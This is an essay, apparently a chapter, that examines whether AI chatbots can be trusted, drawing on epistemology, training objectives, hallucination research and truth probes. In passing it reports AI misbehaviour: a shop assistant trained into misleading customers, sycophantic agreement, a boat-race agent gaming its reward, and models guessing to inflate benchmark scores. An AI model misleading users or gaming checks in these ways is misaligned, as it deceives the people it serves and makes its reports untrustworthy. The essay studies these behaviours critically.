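Duncan Pritchard, one of the philosophers who defend the safety condition on knowledge, applied it to chatbots in August 2026. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that they are generally reliable. The argument can be set out in five steps:

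1. It is appropriate to trust a source of information only if the source is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong.
2. A source can be right 99 per cent of the time and still be unsafe.
3. Generative AI is unsafe. Its hallucinations show that it is indifferent to truth, so it can easily produce falsehoods even though it usually doesn't.
4. Knowledge also requires safety.
5. So someone who believes a thing only because generative AI says so doesn't know it.

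To support the second premise, Pritchard describes a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever anyone pulls the cord. He says nobody should trust it, because on every jump it could easily have stayed shut.

The example doesn't clearly separate safety from reliability, because 99 per cent is a terrible record for a parachute. Over a hundred jumps, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once. An equally reliable, independent reserve cuts the risk of having no working parachute on a given jump from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. So it is hard to tell whether the first parachute is untrustworthy because it could easily fail or just because it fails too often.

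Pritchard's lottery example is better. A man holds a lottery ticket, and before he sees the result he concludes from the long odds that it has lost. He is right, but he doesn't know it, because only a few balls had to fall differently for him to be wrong. If he reads the result in a respected newspaper, he does know. Suppose that the ticket had one chance in 14 million and that the newspaper misprints a result once in 100,000 draws. Then the odds are the more reliable guide, yet most people would say that only the newspaper gives him knowledge. Pritchard adds that the man would be appalled if a friend decided the ticket was bound to lose and tore it up before the result came out.

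Pritchard still needs to show that a chatbot is more like the odds than like the newspaper, and his evidence is how chatbots behave when they hallucinate. An expert who says something false is either trying to get it right and failing, or trying to deceive. A chatbot that has invented a reference usually withdraws it as soon as the user objects. He thinks it would not withdraw the reference so readily if it were confused, and would keep defending it if it were trying to deceive. He concludes that the best remaining explanation is that accuracy was never essential to what the chatbot was doing.

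Pritchard argues separately that people shouldn't trust a chatbot the way they trust a person. That kind of trust requires an informant who believes what she tells us, and he holds that generative AI can't believe its output because it doesn't understand it. He borrows Jennifer Lackey's case of a creationist who teaches evolution very well because it is her job. Her pupils would feel betrayed if they learned she didn't believe it, but he agrees that they can and should rely on what she teaches them. A source can therefore be reliable without believing what it says, so the case against relying on chatbots depends on the claim that they are unsafe.

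### What a retraction shows

Pritchard cites no study for the claim that models readily retract, and the evidence is mixed. Hicks and his co-authors cite 2023 work in which language models asked to support a false claim rarely checked it and confidently produced further falsehoods.

When models do retract a statement, indifference to truth is only one possible explanation. In the Tokyo exchange, the user gave a good reason to retract, that the model had no real-time access, and an honest person would have backed down too. Models also sometimes retract *true* statements when a user objects. This suggests sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that training on approval can produce. Similarly, a witness who saw a red car may say under aggressive questioning that perhaps it was blue, but this doesn't show that her first statement had nothing to do with what she saw.

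Deferring to objections is still a fault, and it makes what a model says after an objection poor evidence. But it shows little about where the first answer came from. A more useful test would be to raise the same objection to a hundred of the model's true statements and a hundred of its false ones. If the model withdrew 90 of the false statements and 20 of the true ones, something in it distinguishes between them, and its first answers may well have drawn on the same information. If it withdrew 90 of each, the retractions would show only that it defers to objections.

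### Indifferent scores and what they select

The argument from training also has a gap. The training score isn't defined in terms of truth, but it doesn't follow that the system is indifferent to truth. Natural selection doesn't favor accuracy as such either, yet the frog's brain states match the positions of flies.

Something similar can happen when the score rewards predicting text. Writers are nearly always right about capital cities, so a model that stores which city is the capital of which country will predict their sentences well. It can then give the right capital in a sentence nobody has written before. Training preserved the stored information because it helped with prediction, just as selection favoured the frog's eyesight because it helped with catching flies. Before its preference training, the shop assistant mostly passed on what it had been told about the product, which is some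 evidence that this can work.

This reply is weaker where writers are often wrong or have written very little, because there the same score selects for a common mistake or a plausible guess. Someone who asks for a minor poet's birthday, for example, is likely to get a date in the right format from roughly the right century. Hicks and his co-authors have a strong argument about cases like this, and users often can't tell whether they are in one.

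### Safety depends on the question

A language model's safety varies a great deal from one question to another, but Pritchard treats generative AI as a single source that is either safe or not. Since a program picks each piece of text partly at random, a user can gauge roughly how safe an answer is by asking again. If she asks for the poet's birthday twenty times and gets eleven different dates, even a correct first answer was unsafe. If she asks for the capital of Germany twenty times, in several wordings, and always gets Berlin, the true answer looks much safer. Repetition can't show that an answer is true, since a jammed thermometer also gives the same reading every time.

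A defender of the argument can compare the random choice of text to a lottery. Even if a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 99.9999 per cent, an unlucky draw could have produced a wrong word. But the comparison doesn't apply when an operator sets the program to pick the most probable piece of text every time. And if such remote possibilities make the chatbot unsafe, they also make the newspaper unsafe, since its typesetter might have slipped.

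For the same reason, an overall error rate does not show whether an answer is safe. Imagine two models that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time on the same hundred questions. The first always gets the same 95 right and the other five wrong. The second has a 5 per cent chance of error each time it answers a question. The first model's correct answers may all be safe, but none of the second's are. Even with the first model, a user who doesn't know which five questions it gets wrong lacks a safe method, because she believes whatever it says and could easily have formed a false belief on a neighbouring question. If she knows that it is dependable on capitals and bad at birthdays, she can use a safe method, which is to believe it only about capitals.

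Pritchard's strongest evidence of fragility may be that a model can describe one picture correctly and another quite wrongly, though the two differ by a few pixels and look identical to a person. If a model has this flaw, a tiny change in the input could easily have turned a true answer into a false one. However, the study he cites is from 2019, and each new system has to be tested for the problem.

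Tools can also make a chatbot's answers depend on the facts. If a chatbot reads a clock before saying what time it is in Tokyo, its answer changes with the time. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, notes that web search and filters can make answers more accurate but that hallucinations persist. A system can still search for the wrong thing or misreport a page it found.

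A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which model was tested, on which questions, and whether it could search. Deliberately difficult questions will give a much higher rate than a sample of what people ordinarily ask. Pritchard gives no rates, and the figures DeVilling cites date from 2022 to 2024, so neither paper establishes how often the models of 2026 hallucinate. The third premise needs to be a claim about how easily a particular system goes wrong on a particular sort of question, but without such figures it is a claim about what kind of thing a chatbot is. Whether a source is indifferent to truth or sincere but muddled, its safety depends on how easily it goes wrong.

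Pritchard limits his conclusion to current generative AI, and allows that a later kind might be safe. He also limits it to people whose sole basis for a belief is the AI's output. Someone who has independent support for a chatbot's answer can gain knowledge by using it. For instance, if the chatbot gives her a reference, she can look the article up in a library catalogue and read it. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is not an independent check, since the same model produces both answers, and it may change its answer whether the first one was right or wrong.

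## What training and tools tie a system's answers to

The shop assistant in Liang and colleagues' experiment learned to mislead customers because its training rewarded answers that satisfied them. Nobody wrote an instruction telling it to mislead. In 1960, Arthur Samuel and Norbert Wiener disagreed about whether a system like that still does "what it is programmed to do", in a dispute over Samuel's checkers program.

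### Samuel, Wiener and the checkers program

Samuel, a researcher at IBM, wrote the program in his spare time. It looked at least three moves ahead and scored each position it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of several measurements of the position, such as how many more pieces the program had than its opponent. It then worked backwards to its next move, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. Samuel gave it the rules, a list of measurements that might matter and what he called a sense of direction. For most of the measurements he didn't specify the weight, or even whether a high value was good or bad.

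In 1959, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that his program could learn to play better than he did after 8 or 10 hours of practice. The program could easily beat novices, but its fame gave people the false impression that checkers was a solved game, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) used programs like this one to attack the idea that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. He pointed out that a machine that revises its weights after studying won and lost games can beat its programmer with tactics he didn't foresee. He wrote that such machines escape from "the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they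 build, but argued that the understanding might come long after the machine has finished its task.

Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. In extracts printed in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out that has not been put in. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. He held this view for the rest of his career. In draft comments on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worry about automation "almost paranoid".

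The two men agreed about what the program did. Samuel had not put in the final weights, and if he had known them he would not have needed a learning procedure. He put in the procedure that produced them, and he counted whatever followed from it as his own. Turing's point about consequences applies here, because Samuel could put in the procedure without knowing what weights it would produce.

Samuel has a stronger case when it comes to the score, because practice makes the program better at whatever the score rewards. One term in it rewarded having more pieces than the opponent. Samuel noted that reversing the sign of that term would make the program play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose pieces, and that the same learning procedure would make it better at losing them. He called the sign one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

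A score can also leave out something its author wanted. Two kings nearly always beat one, so once the program had stored all such positions as wins, every move it considered led to a win, and the score did not favor the one that finished the game. Samuel had to lower the score slightly for each move of delay. Wiener imagined a more serious case, a machine that learns to conduct a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" and lose everything the country cares about.

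A trained system does what people programmed it to do in the sense that it improves by the score they chose. Its answers will follow the truth to the extent that the truth affects that score. This is easy to arrange in checkers, because a computer can apply the rules to determine who has won. No computer can look up whether an arbitrary sentence is true, so developers of language models use scores that are less directly connected with truth.

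### Predicting the next piece of text

The first score measures how well the model predicts existing writing. If the model gives a text *x* the probability p̂(*x*), its loss on that text is −log p̂(*x*), and training tries to make the average loss small:

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(*x*)], with *x* drawn from the training text.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so its loss is the sum of the losses on the pieces. If the writer put "Berlin" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss on that piece is 0.11, using natural logarithms. If the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

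Truth affects this score because writers get most things right. But when many writers repeat the same falsehood, a model can score worse by giving the truth a higher probability. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who finish a certain sentence do so correctly and 30 per cent repeat a myth. A model that gives the true version a probability of 0.7 and the myth 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that gives the true version 0.99 and the myth 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39, because its probabilities are further from the proportions in the text. If those proportions were reversed, the best-scoring model would give the myth a probability of 0.7.

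*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which language models reproduced errors from their training text.

Some of the mathematical work on hallucination defines it without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks. If an article gives the wrong length for a river, a model that repeats the error isn't hallucinating by this definition, but one that gives the correct length is. The definition makes theorems easier to prove, but a low hallucination rate in this sense would show only that a model's statements match its sources.

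### Why prediction leads to hallucination

Kalai and his co-authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that a model trained to predict text would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. They support this by comparing writing statements with classifying them.

Suppose a model could produce 1,000 plausible false statements. We can use the model as a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 in 1,000. If 200 of the false statements pass, the model will write one of those 200 more than 20 per cent of the time. On a test mixture of half true statements and half false ones picked at random, the same 200 add only 10 percentage points to the classifier's error rate. In general, the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in classifying. The exact theorem subtracts two terms that are usually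 small: the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, and a measure of the model's miscalibration, meaning how far its probabilities diverge from the frequencies in the text.

This matters because researchers understand well when classifiers fail. A good classifier rarely gets spelling wrong, because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. Someone who has never read a person's birthday can't work it out from other people's, and a guess will probably be wrong because 364 of the 365 possible dates are.

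Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance of encountering something new. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only on prediction should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. With a hundred million training examples, the exact bound is lower by about two percentage points, plus any miscalibration. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because every capital appears in the text many times.

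Training a model to predict text keeps its miscalibration small, because a model that could lower its loss just by scaling its probabilities up or down hasn't finished training. So the same training that makes the model's probabilities match the text also makes it produce a plausible date for a person it has no information about.

A system can also answer wrongly when the question contains the answer. In 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, it answered 2 or 3. The model received the word in chunks, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

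Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable. A question-and-answer database with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. It would also be a programmed system, and useless for most of what people ask chatbots. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* similarly argues that a model can always decline to answer, even though no model will be right about everything, because some questions have no answer anyone can find.

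### Pleasing a human judge

For the second score, developers show people several answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. The developers then adjust the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely.

Truth affects this score whenever the judges can recognize it. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback reduces the common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that a model learns from its training text, so training on the second score can correct some of the errors introduced by training on the first.

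The training procedure uses only the judges' choices, which can differ from the truth when judges can't check an answer or don't bother to. Suppose a user states something false and asks for comment. One answer agrees with him and the other politely corrects him. If judges check one case in five and otherwise choose the answer that agrees, that answer wins 80 per cent of the comparisons. If they checked every case, it would win none.

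In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable. The company explained that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. The shop assistant is a similar case, because its customers could not check what it told them.

Reynolds describes a sycophantic system as one that accurately tracks the wrong target. Its answers depend closely on what people approve of, which is itself a fact about the world. The test for truth-tracking shows this dependence. If a user asks the same question twice, saying first that they think the answer is yes and then that they think it is no, the system will agree both times, even though the fact in question hasn't changed. Unlike Frankfurt's bullshitter, who ignores the facts, the system responds reliably to one fact, which is what the user wants to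 hear.

### Passing an automatic check

The third score is a *verifiable reward*. A program checks the model's answer, for instance by running the model's code on a set of tests or by checking each step of a formal proof. An answer of 54 for 7 × 8 fails, even if it sounds confident and many people would have accepted it.

Reynolds stresses that a test, unlike approval, compares the answer with a standard fixed independently of whether anyone likes the answer, so not all training after the prediction stage is training to please. He adds that the benefit extends only to what the checker covers. Arithmetic and a great deal of code have good automatic checks, but nobody can write one for whether a biography is fair.

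When a system can pass the check without doing the task, its score no longer tracks truth. If a programmer tests a sorting program on three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists and prints the right one will pass, though it can't sort anything. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did, the kind of victory on points that Wiener described.

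A checker can also be mistaken. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that four used another language model for some or all of the marking. Such a marker may accept a wrong answer that sounds right.

### When guessing pays

Nine of those ten tests mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues think this is why hallucinations persist through the later stages of training.

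Suppose a model has probability *c* of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, the expected score is *c* for answering and 0 for abstaining, so guessing is better however small *c* is. Imagine two models that each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first always guesses, and can expect 64 points and 36 false statements. A ranking by accuracy puts it above the second, which answers "I don't know" to the other 40 questions and gets 60 points with no false statements.

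The remedy is to subtract points for errors. Choose a threshold *t*, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 per cent confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should say that it doesn't know. At 80 per cent confidence it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under this penalty, the model that always guesses drops from 64 points to −44, and the other stays at 60.

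Kalai and colleagues want test makers to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess freely when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

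A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model chose to give were wrong, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence. At a penalty of 9, it means that more than a tenth were wrong. The questions were obscure, and the figures don't carry over to ordinary ones, but they show that the models should have declined to answer far more often.

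The argument about incentives has a gap, because a test for comparing finished models is not a training score. Kalai and colleagues answer that developers optimize for such tests throughout development, for example when they choose training data. They illustrate the pressure with two models tested on the same questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

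Penalties also have limits, because they make a model's decision to answer depend on its confidence. A model that is 95 per cent confident in a myth will still answer at any of these thresholds.

### Inherited and live correction

All three scores affect the weights during training. Once developers fix the weights, later events can't change them, so a model working from its weights alone will keep giving the old answer. Reynolds bases his account of truth-tracking on this point.

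A textbook figure for the melting point of lead has survived generations of chemists who measured it and corrected one another. A model that learned the figure from their writing benefits from those corrections, which Reynolds calls *derivative answerability*. This requires that the writers were correcting their statements against the facts. A model trained on propaganda lacks it, because propagandists correct their text according to what persuades people. A verifiable reward can strengthen derivative answerability, because the checker compared answers with an independent standard during training. But Reynolds says that a model that learned arithmetic from a checker still can't determine whether today's figure is right.

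For that, a system needs *live answerability*, a route by which a new fact can reach the answer it is giving now. A search engine, a program that runs code, or a measuring instrument can provide one. Reynolds therefore assesses the whole arrangement of model, tools and reviewers and not the model alone. An arrangement can correct its own fresh errors if it meets five conditions:

1. The relevant facts reach it.
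2. It can detect a mismatch between the facts and its output.
3. The check doesn't simply repeat the error it is meant to catch.
4. The mismatch is specific enough to show what to change.
5. The arrangement then makes a change for the better, in time to matter.

A model that writes a program and runs it can meet all five conditions. When a test fails and the error message gives the line number, the model rewrites that line and runs the test again. Reynolds also describes a monitor that checks a thermometer against a separate standard and raises an alarm when the thermometer drifts. If everyone ignores the alarm, the arrangement meets the first four conditions but can't correct anything.

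A system can use a search tool and still not get the fact it needs. The search may return an outdated page, half of the relevant passage, or a text that uses the same words about something else, and the answer then looks well sourced anyway. When a user's counterexample leads a chatbot to withdraw a claim, the correction usually lasts only for that conversation, and the next user gets the original claim.

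Hicks and his co-authors say that a chatbot is indifferent to the facts. Reynolds thinks the trouble is that the relevant facts can't reach the chatbot, so the remedy is to give them a route in rather than to improve its attitude. An advantage of his diagnosis is that we can use it to predict which remedy will work for which fault.

### Which tool should help with which task

The table gives the main predictions.

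| What the arrangement has | Where it should do well | Where errors should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Text learned in training | Facts that many texts state consistently | Recent, obscure or local facts, and measurements |
| Training on human ratings | Conversation, and claims that raters can check | Claims that raters can't check |
| Search | Recent facts and facts on record | Questions that need an observation or an experiment |
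| Calculators and running code | Tasks where it calls the right tool, especially if it revises after seeing the result | Wrong choice of tool, old data, passing a test without doing the task |
| Images and sound | Recognizing what is in view | Exact measurement |
| Expert review or practical results | Tasks with prompt, competent feedback | Tasks with rare or superficial feedback |

Reynolds proposes an experiment with two sets of medical questions. One set asks for recorded information, such as what a guideline recommends. The other asks about a particular patient and requires a current measurement. Search should help mainly with the first set and a measuring tool mainly with the second. If search alone helped equally with both, that would count against his account.

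Reynolds concedes that a simpler theory makes the same prediction. On that theory, tools help just because they supply relevant information, and the distinctions between routes add nothing. To test between the two theories, he proposes comparing two checkers that receive the same information and are equally accurate on their own, one related to the model being checked and one trained separately. If his account is right, the checker that shares fewer of the model's errors should correct more of them. Nobody has yet run these tests on real systems. Reynolds has tried the comparison method only on simulated data, which can show that the analysis works but not that his predictions are true.

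Some existing results bear on the predictions. The shop assistant's false claims fit the second row. Reynolds cites a 2021 finding by Shuster and colleagues that retrieving documents reduces hallucination in conversation. That agrees with the third row, but it concerns much older models and doesn't compare tasks that need records with tasks that need something else. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 needed no tool to get the spelling of "DEEPSEEK" right, because the letters were already in the question and the model only had to go through them.

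In the experiment with the four models of late 2025, Kalai and colleagues also had each model write two independent answers to every question and then judge whether they agreed. If they did, the model gave the first answer; otherwise it said that it didn't know. Under ordinary marking, this reduced errors but also accuracy. Reynolds would expect roughly this result, since a second answer from the same model adds no new facts and can only reveal that the first was unreliable. When the instructions stated the penalty, the method raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where the model had to answer and chose the better of its two attempts. So a model can sometimes improve its accuracy by comparing its own answers, without any new contact with the world, but the comparison won't catch an error it makes both times, such as the same wrong date.

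A separate checker might catch that date, provided it doesn't share the error. Reynolds describes a coding agent from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which a second system examines each proposed action and blocks the ones it judges destructive. This checker looks for harm rather than falsehood, but the arrangement is the same. Anthropic improved it by giving it more information about the files the agent was working on. According to Reynolds, nobody measured whether this made the checker's mistakes any less like the agent's.

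## Whether trained models distinguish true from false internally

The checkers that Reynolds describes examine what a system is about to do or say. Researchers can also examine the numbers a language model computes while producing its answer, and test whether they differ between true and false statements. If they do, and if the difference affects what the model writes, then the claim that the model only follows what sounds plausible is too strong. Such a difference would also help explain Liang and colleagues' shop assistant, whose multiple-choice answers suggested that it still had the information it was misreporting to customers.

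Training rewards a model only for predicting text, but that doesn't settle whether the model distinguishes true from false internally, as the example of the frog's eyesight showed. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) and propose looking inside the model.

### How a truth probe is built

When a language model processes a sentence, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and recalculates the list in a series of steps called layers. A small model may use about four thousand numbers per piece. A truth probe is a simple classifier that receives these numbers, but not the sentence, and classes the sentence as true or false. Building one takes four steps:

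1. Collect statements whose truth nobody disputes, such as "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is in Peru", and label each one true or false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last piece of the statement.
3. Find a direction in the space of activations that separates the two groups. The simplest method is to average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. To score a statement, multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and add up the products.
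4. Score statements on another topic, which played no part in step 3.

The last step is essential because, with four thousand numbers and only a few hundred statements, some direction will almost always separate the two groups, even if the labels are random.

Researchers often report a probe's success as its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a direction to the open model Qwen3-32B, using four sets of 354 statements about cities, Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both. It then used the direction to score 200 other statements in 15 versions of the model, and the AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00. A probe with a high AUC can still be an unreliable lie detector, because when the threshold was set so that only 1 per cent of the false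 statements passed as true, this one typically recognized just half of the true ones.

### What a probe can pick up instead of truth

The true statements in such a collection, such as "Riga is in Latvia", are also statements that people often write, that most people would accept and that anyone can look up. A probe that responds to any of these properties will score well even if it does not respond to truth.

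In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without human labels. They ran a statement and its negation through a model and looked for a probe whose two outputs, *p* for the statement and *q* for the negation, made this penalty small:

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is large when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second is large when the probe doesn't clearly reject either sentence. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25, and two outputs of 0.9 give 1.45. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), the method showed that models represent whether a statement is true even when they give the wrong answer. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that properties other than truth also keep the penalty small. If most Westerners believe a statement, they generally don't believe its negation, so a probe for popular opinion would have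 just as small a penalty.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network on labelled statements and reported high accuracy, but their statements included no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann added some, such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler suggested a reason in 2024. As *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) summarizes it, a model's activations vary with truth along one direction that is the same for all statements, and along a second that depends on whether the statement is negated. The table uses invented activations of two numbers each to show how this can make a probe fail. The first number is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second equals the first in plain statements and has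 the opposite sign in negated ones. Training a probe on only the plain statements gives the direction (2, 2), while training it on all four statements gives (2, 0).

| Statement | Activations | Score after training on plain statements | Score after training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia (true) | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Riga is in Peru (false) | (−1, −1) | −4 | −2 |
| Riga is not in Peru (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
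| Riga is not in Latvia (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |

The first probe is perfect on plain statements but useless on negated ones, even though the model represents the truth of all four equally well. This may not be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes still failed after being trained on some other negated sentences.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that subtracting a model's average internal activations for false statements from its average for true ones gave directions that carried over from one topic to another, including to negated statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with a classifier that receives only the wording. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the wording classifier got 50 per cent of negated translation statements right, while the probes got 96 and 99 per cent on two sizes of Meta's Llama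 2. So telltale words can't explain the result. The comparison doesn't rule out frequency as an explanation, because the wording classifier has no information about how often people write a sentence.

The wording classifier and both probes did badly in one of Marks and Tegmark's tests. The classifier was trained on statements that one number is *larger* than another, and it misjudged every statement that one number is *smaller*. Presumably it had learned that true statements put the larger number first. The probe on the smaller Llama 2 model got 7 per cent right, so it had probably learned much the same cue. The probe on the larger model got 55 per cent right.

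### Boards and orbits

Researchers have also studied whether a model that predicts sequences represents whatever produces them. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Using probes, they could determine from the model's activations what was on each square. When they altered the activations as if a disc had changed colour, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

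In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give evidence that models trained to predict Othello moves represent less than the whole position. They trained such models further to output the board. The resulting boards often contained mistakes, but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The models had recovered enough of the board to predict which moves could come next, and their original training had rewarded only that prediction.

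Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' orbits, but Isaac Newton found the law behind them: the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a model to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions, even in systems it had not been trained on. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, supplying 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, but its force predictions were poor.

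They also trained it on forces in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its output. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), so it did not depend on the distance from the sun. When the researchers gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

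The orbit model still tracks the planets' motion, since its prediction would have been different, and correct, if a planet had started somewhere else. A thermometer likewise tracks the temperature without containing a theory of heat. The experiment undermines the hope that a system which predicts one thing accurately must have the general law, and so will answer new questions about the same planets. The model was small and had learned only from orbits, whereas a large language model can at least state Newton's law, because people have written it down many times.

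### Four conditions for a belief

Nearly all the theories of knowledge discussed earlier require belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *accuracy*: the state mostly matches the truth on questions where the model should have learned the answer;
- *coherence*: the state is consistent across negations, combinations and rewordings of a statement;
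- *uniformity*: the same probe can detect the state whatever the topic;
- *use*: the model draws on the state in producing its output.

They require accuracy because a model's beliefs are supposed to explain why it is so successful, and only true beliefs could do that. Models meet this condition well for simple, well-documented facts. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and found an AUC of at least 0.96 on plain statements about topics such as cities and animals.

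However, most probes classify statements only as "true" or "false", and a model may have no information either way. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third category, "neither". They tested 16 open models, with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights, on three sets of statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. Each set included statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Two-way probes often confidently classified these as true or false. A three-way probe that used every token in the statement, not only the last, did much better. The directions it found for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, and "neither" had a separate signal.

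This third signal could be useful, since a model that distinguishes "false" from "no information" could use that distinction to say "I don't know". But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had a program invent the cities, medicines and words, and the names look odd. The probe may be responding to an unfamiliar name rather than to the lack of information about the statement. Real but obscure villages would make a better test, and the researchers agree that their invented cases need further checking.

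Accuracy also depends on what the model learned in training. Some of the 15 versions in *Social Priors* were trained further on texts describing one of four conflicting worlds. In all 12 testable cases, negating the claims of a version's own world lowered their scores, and negating the claims of the other three raised them. The same probe therefore scored different worlds as true in different versions, depending on what each had learned. This is how a belief should behave, but it means that a truth probe can't correct a model that has learned something false.

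Models do less well on coherence. Haller and colleagues altered statements without changing their meaning, by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, translating them into French and Spanish, or reordering the words the way Yoda speaks in *Star Wars*. They trained over 2,000 probes on ten models, with new probes for each kind of alteration, so that no probe would fail just because it had never encountered such sentences. They measured how unfamiliar a statement was to the model by its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the model's average loss per piece of text. If the model gives every piece a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10.

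As perplexity rose, true statements became harder to separate from false ones on all four question sets, even for questions the model answered correctly in their original form. Separation declined fastest in the largest model, which has 70 billion weights. Translating the statements reduced separation more than the effect on perplexity would predict. Negating them did not reduce it, which suggests that the earlier trouble with negated sentences came from the probes, not the models.

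Some of these alterations are harsher than anything users type, and machine translation can change whether a statement is true. People also judge a garbled sentence less reliably than a clean one. But a person who believes that Riga is in Latvia doesn't stop believing it when someone puts the words in an unusual order. The result suggests that probes partly detect whether a statement resembles text the model was trained on.

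Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured another kind of coherence, the way a model's beliefs fit together. A model may support "Oslo is in Norway" strongly and still not have ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden". Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile than its belief that Paris is in France, even if a probe gives the two the same probability. They define the stability of a believed statement P as

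γ(P) = the share of statements *x* for which Pr(P given x) > t,

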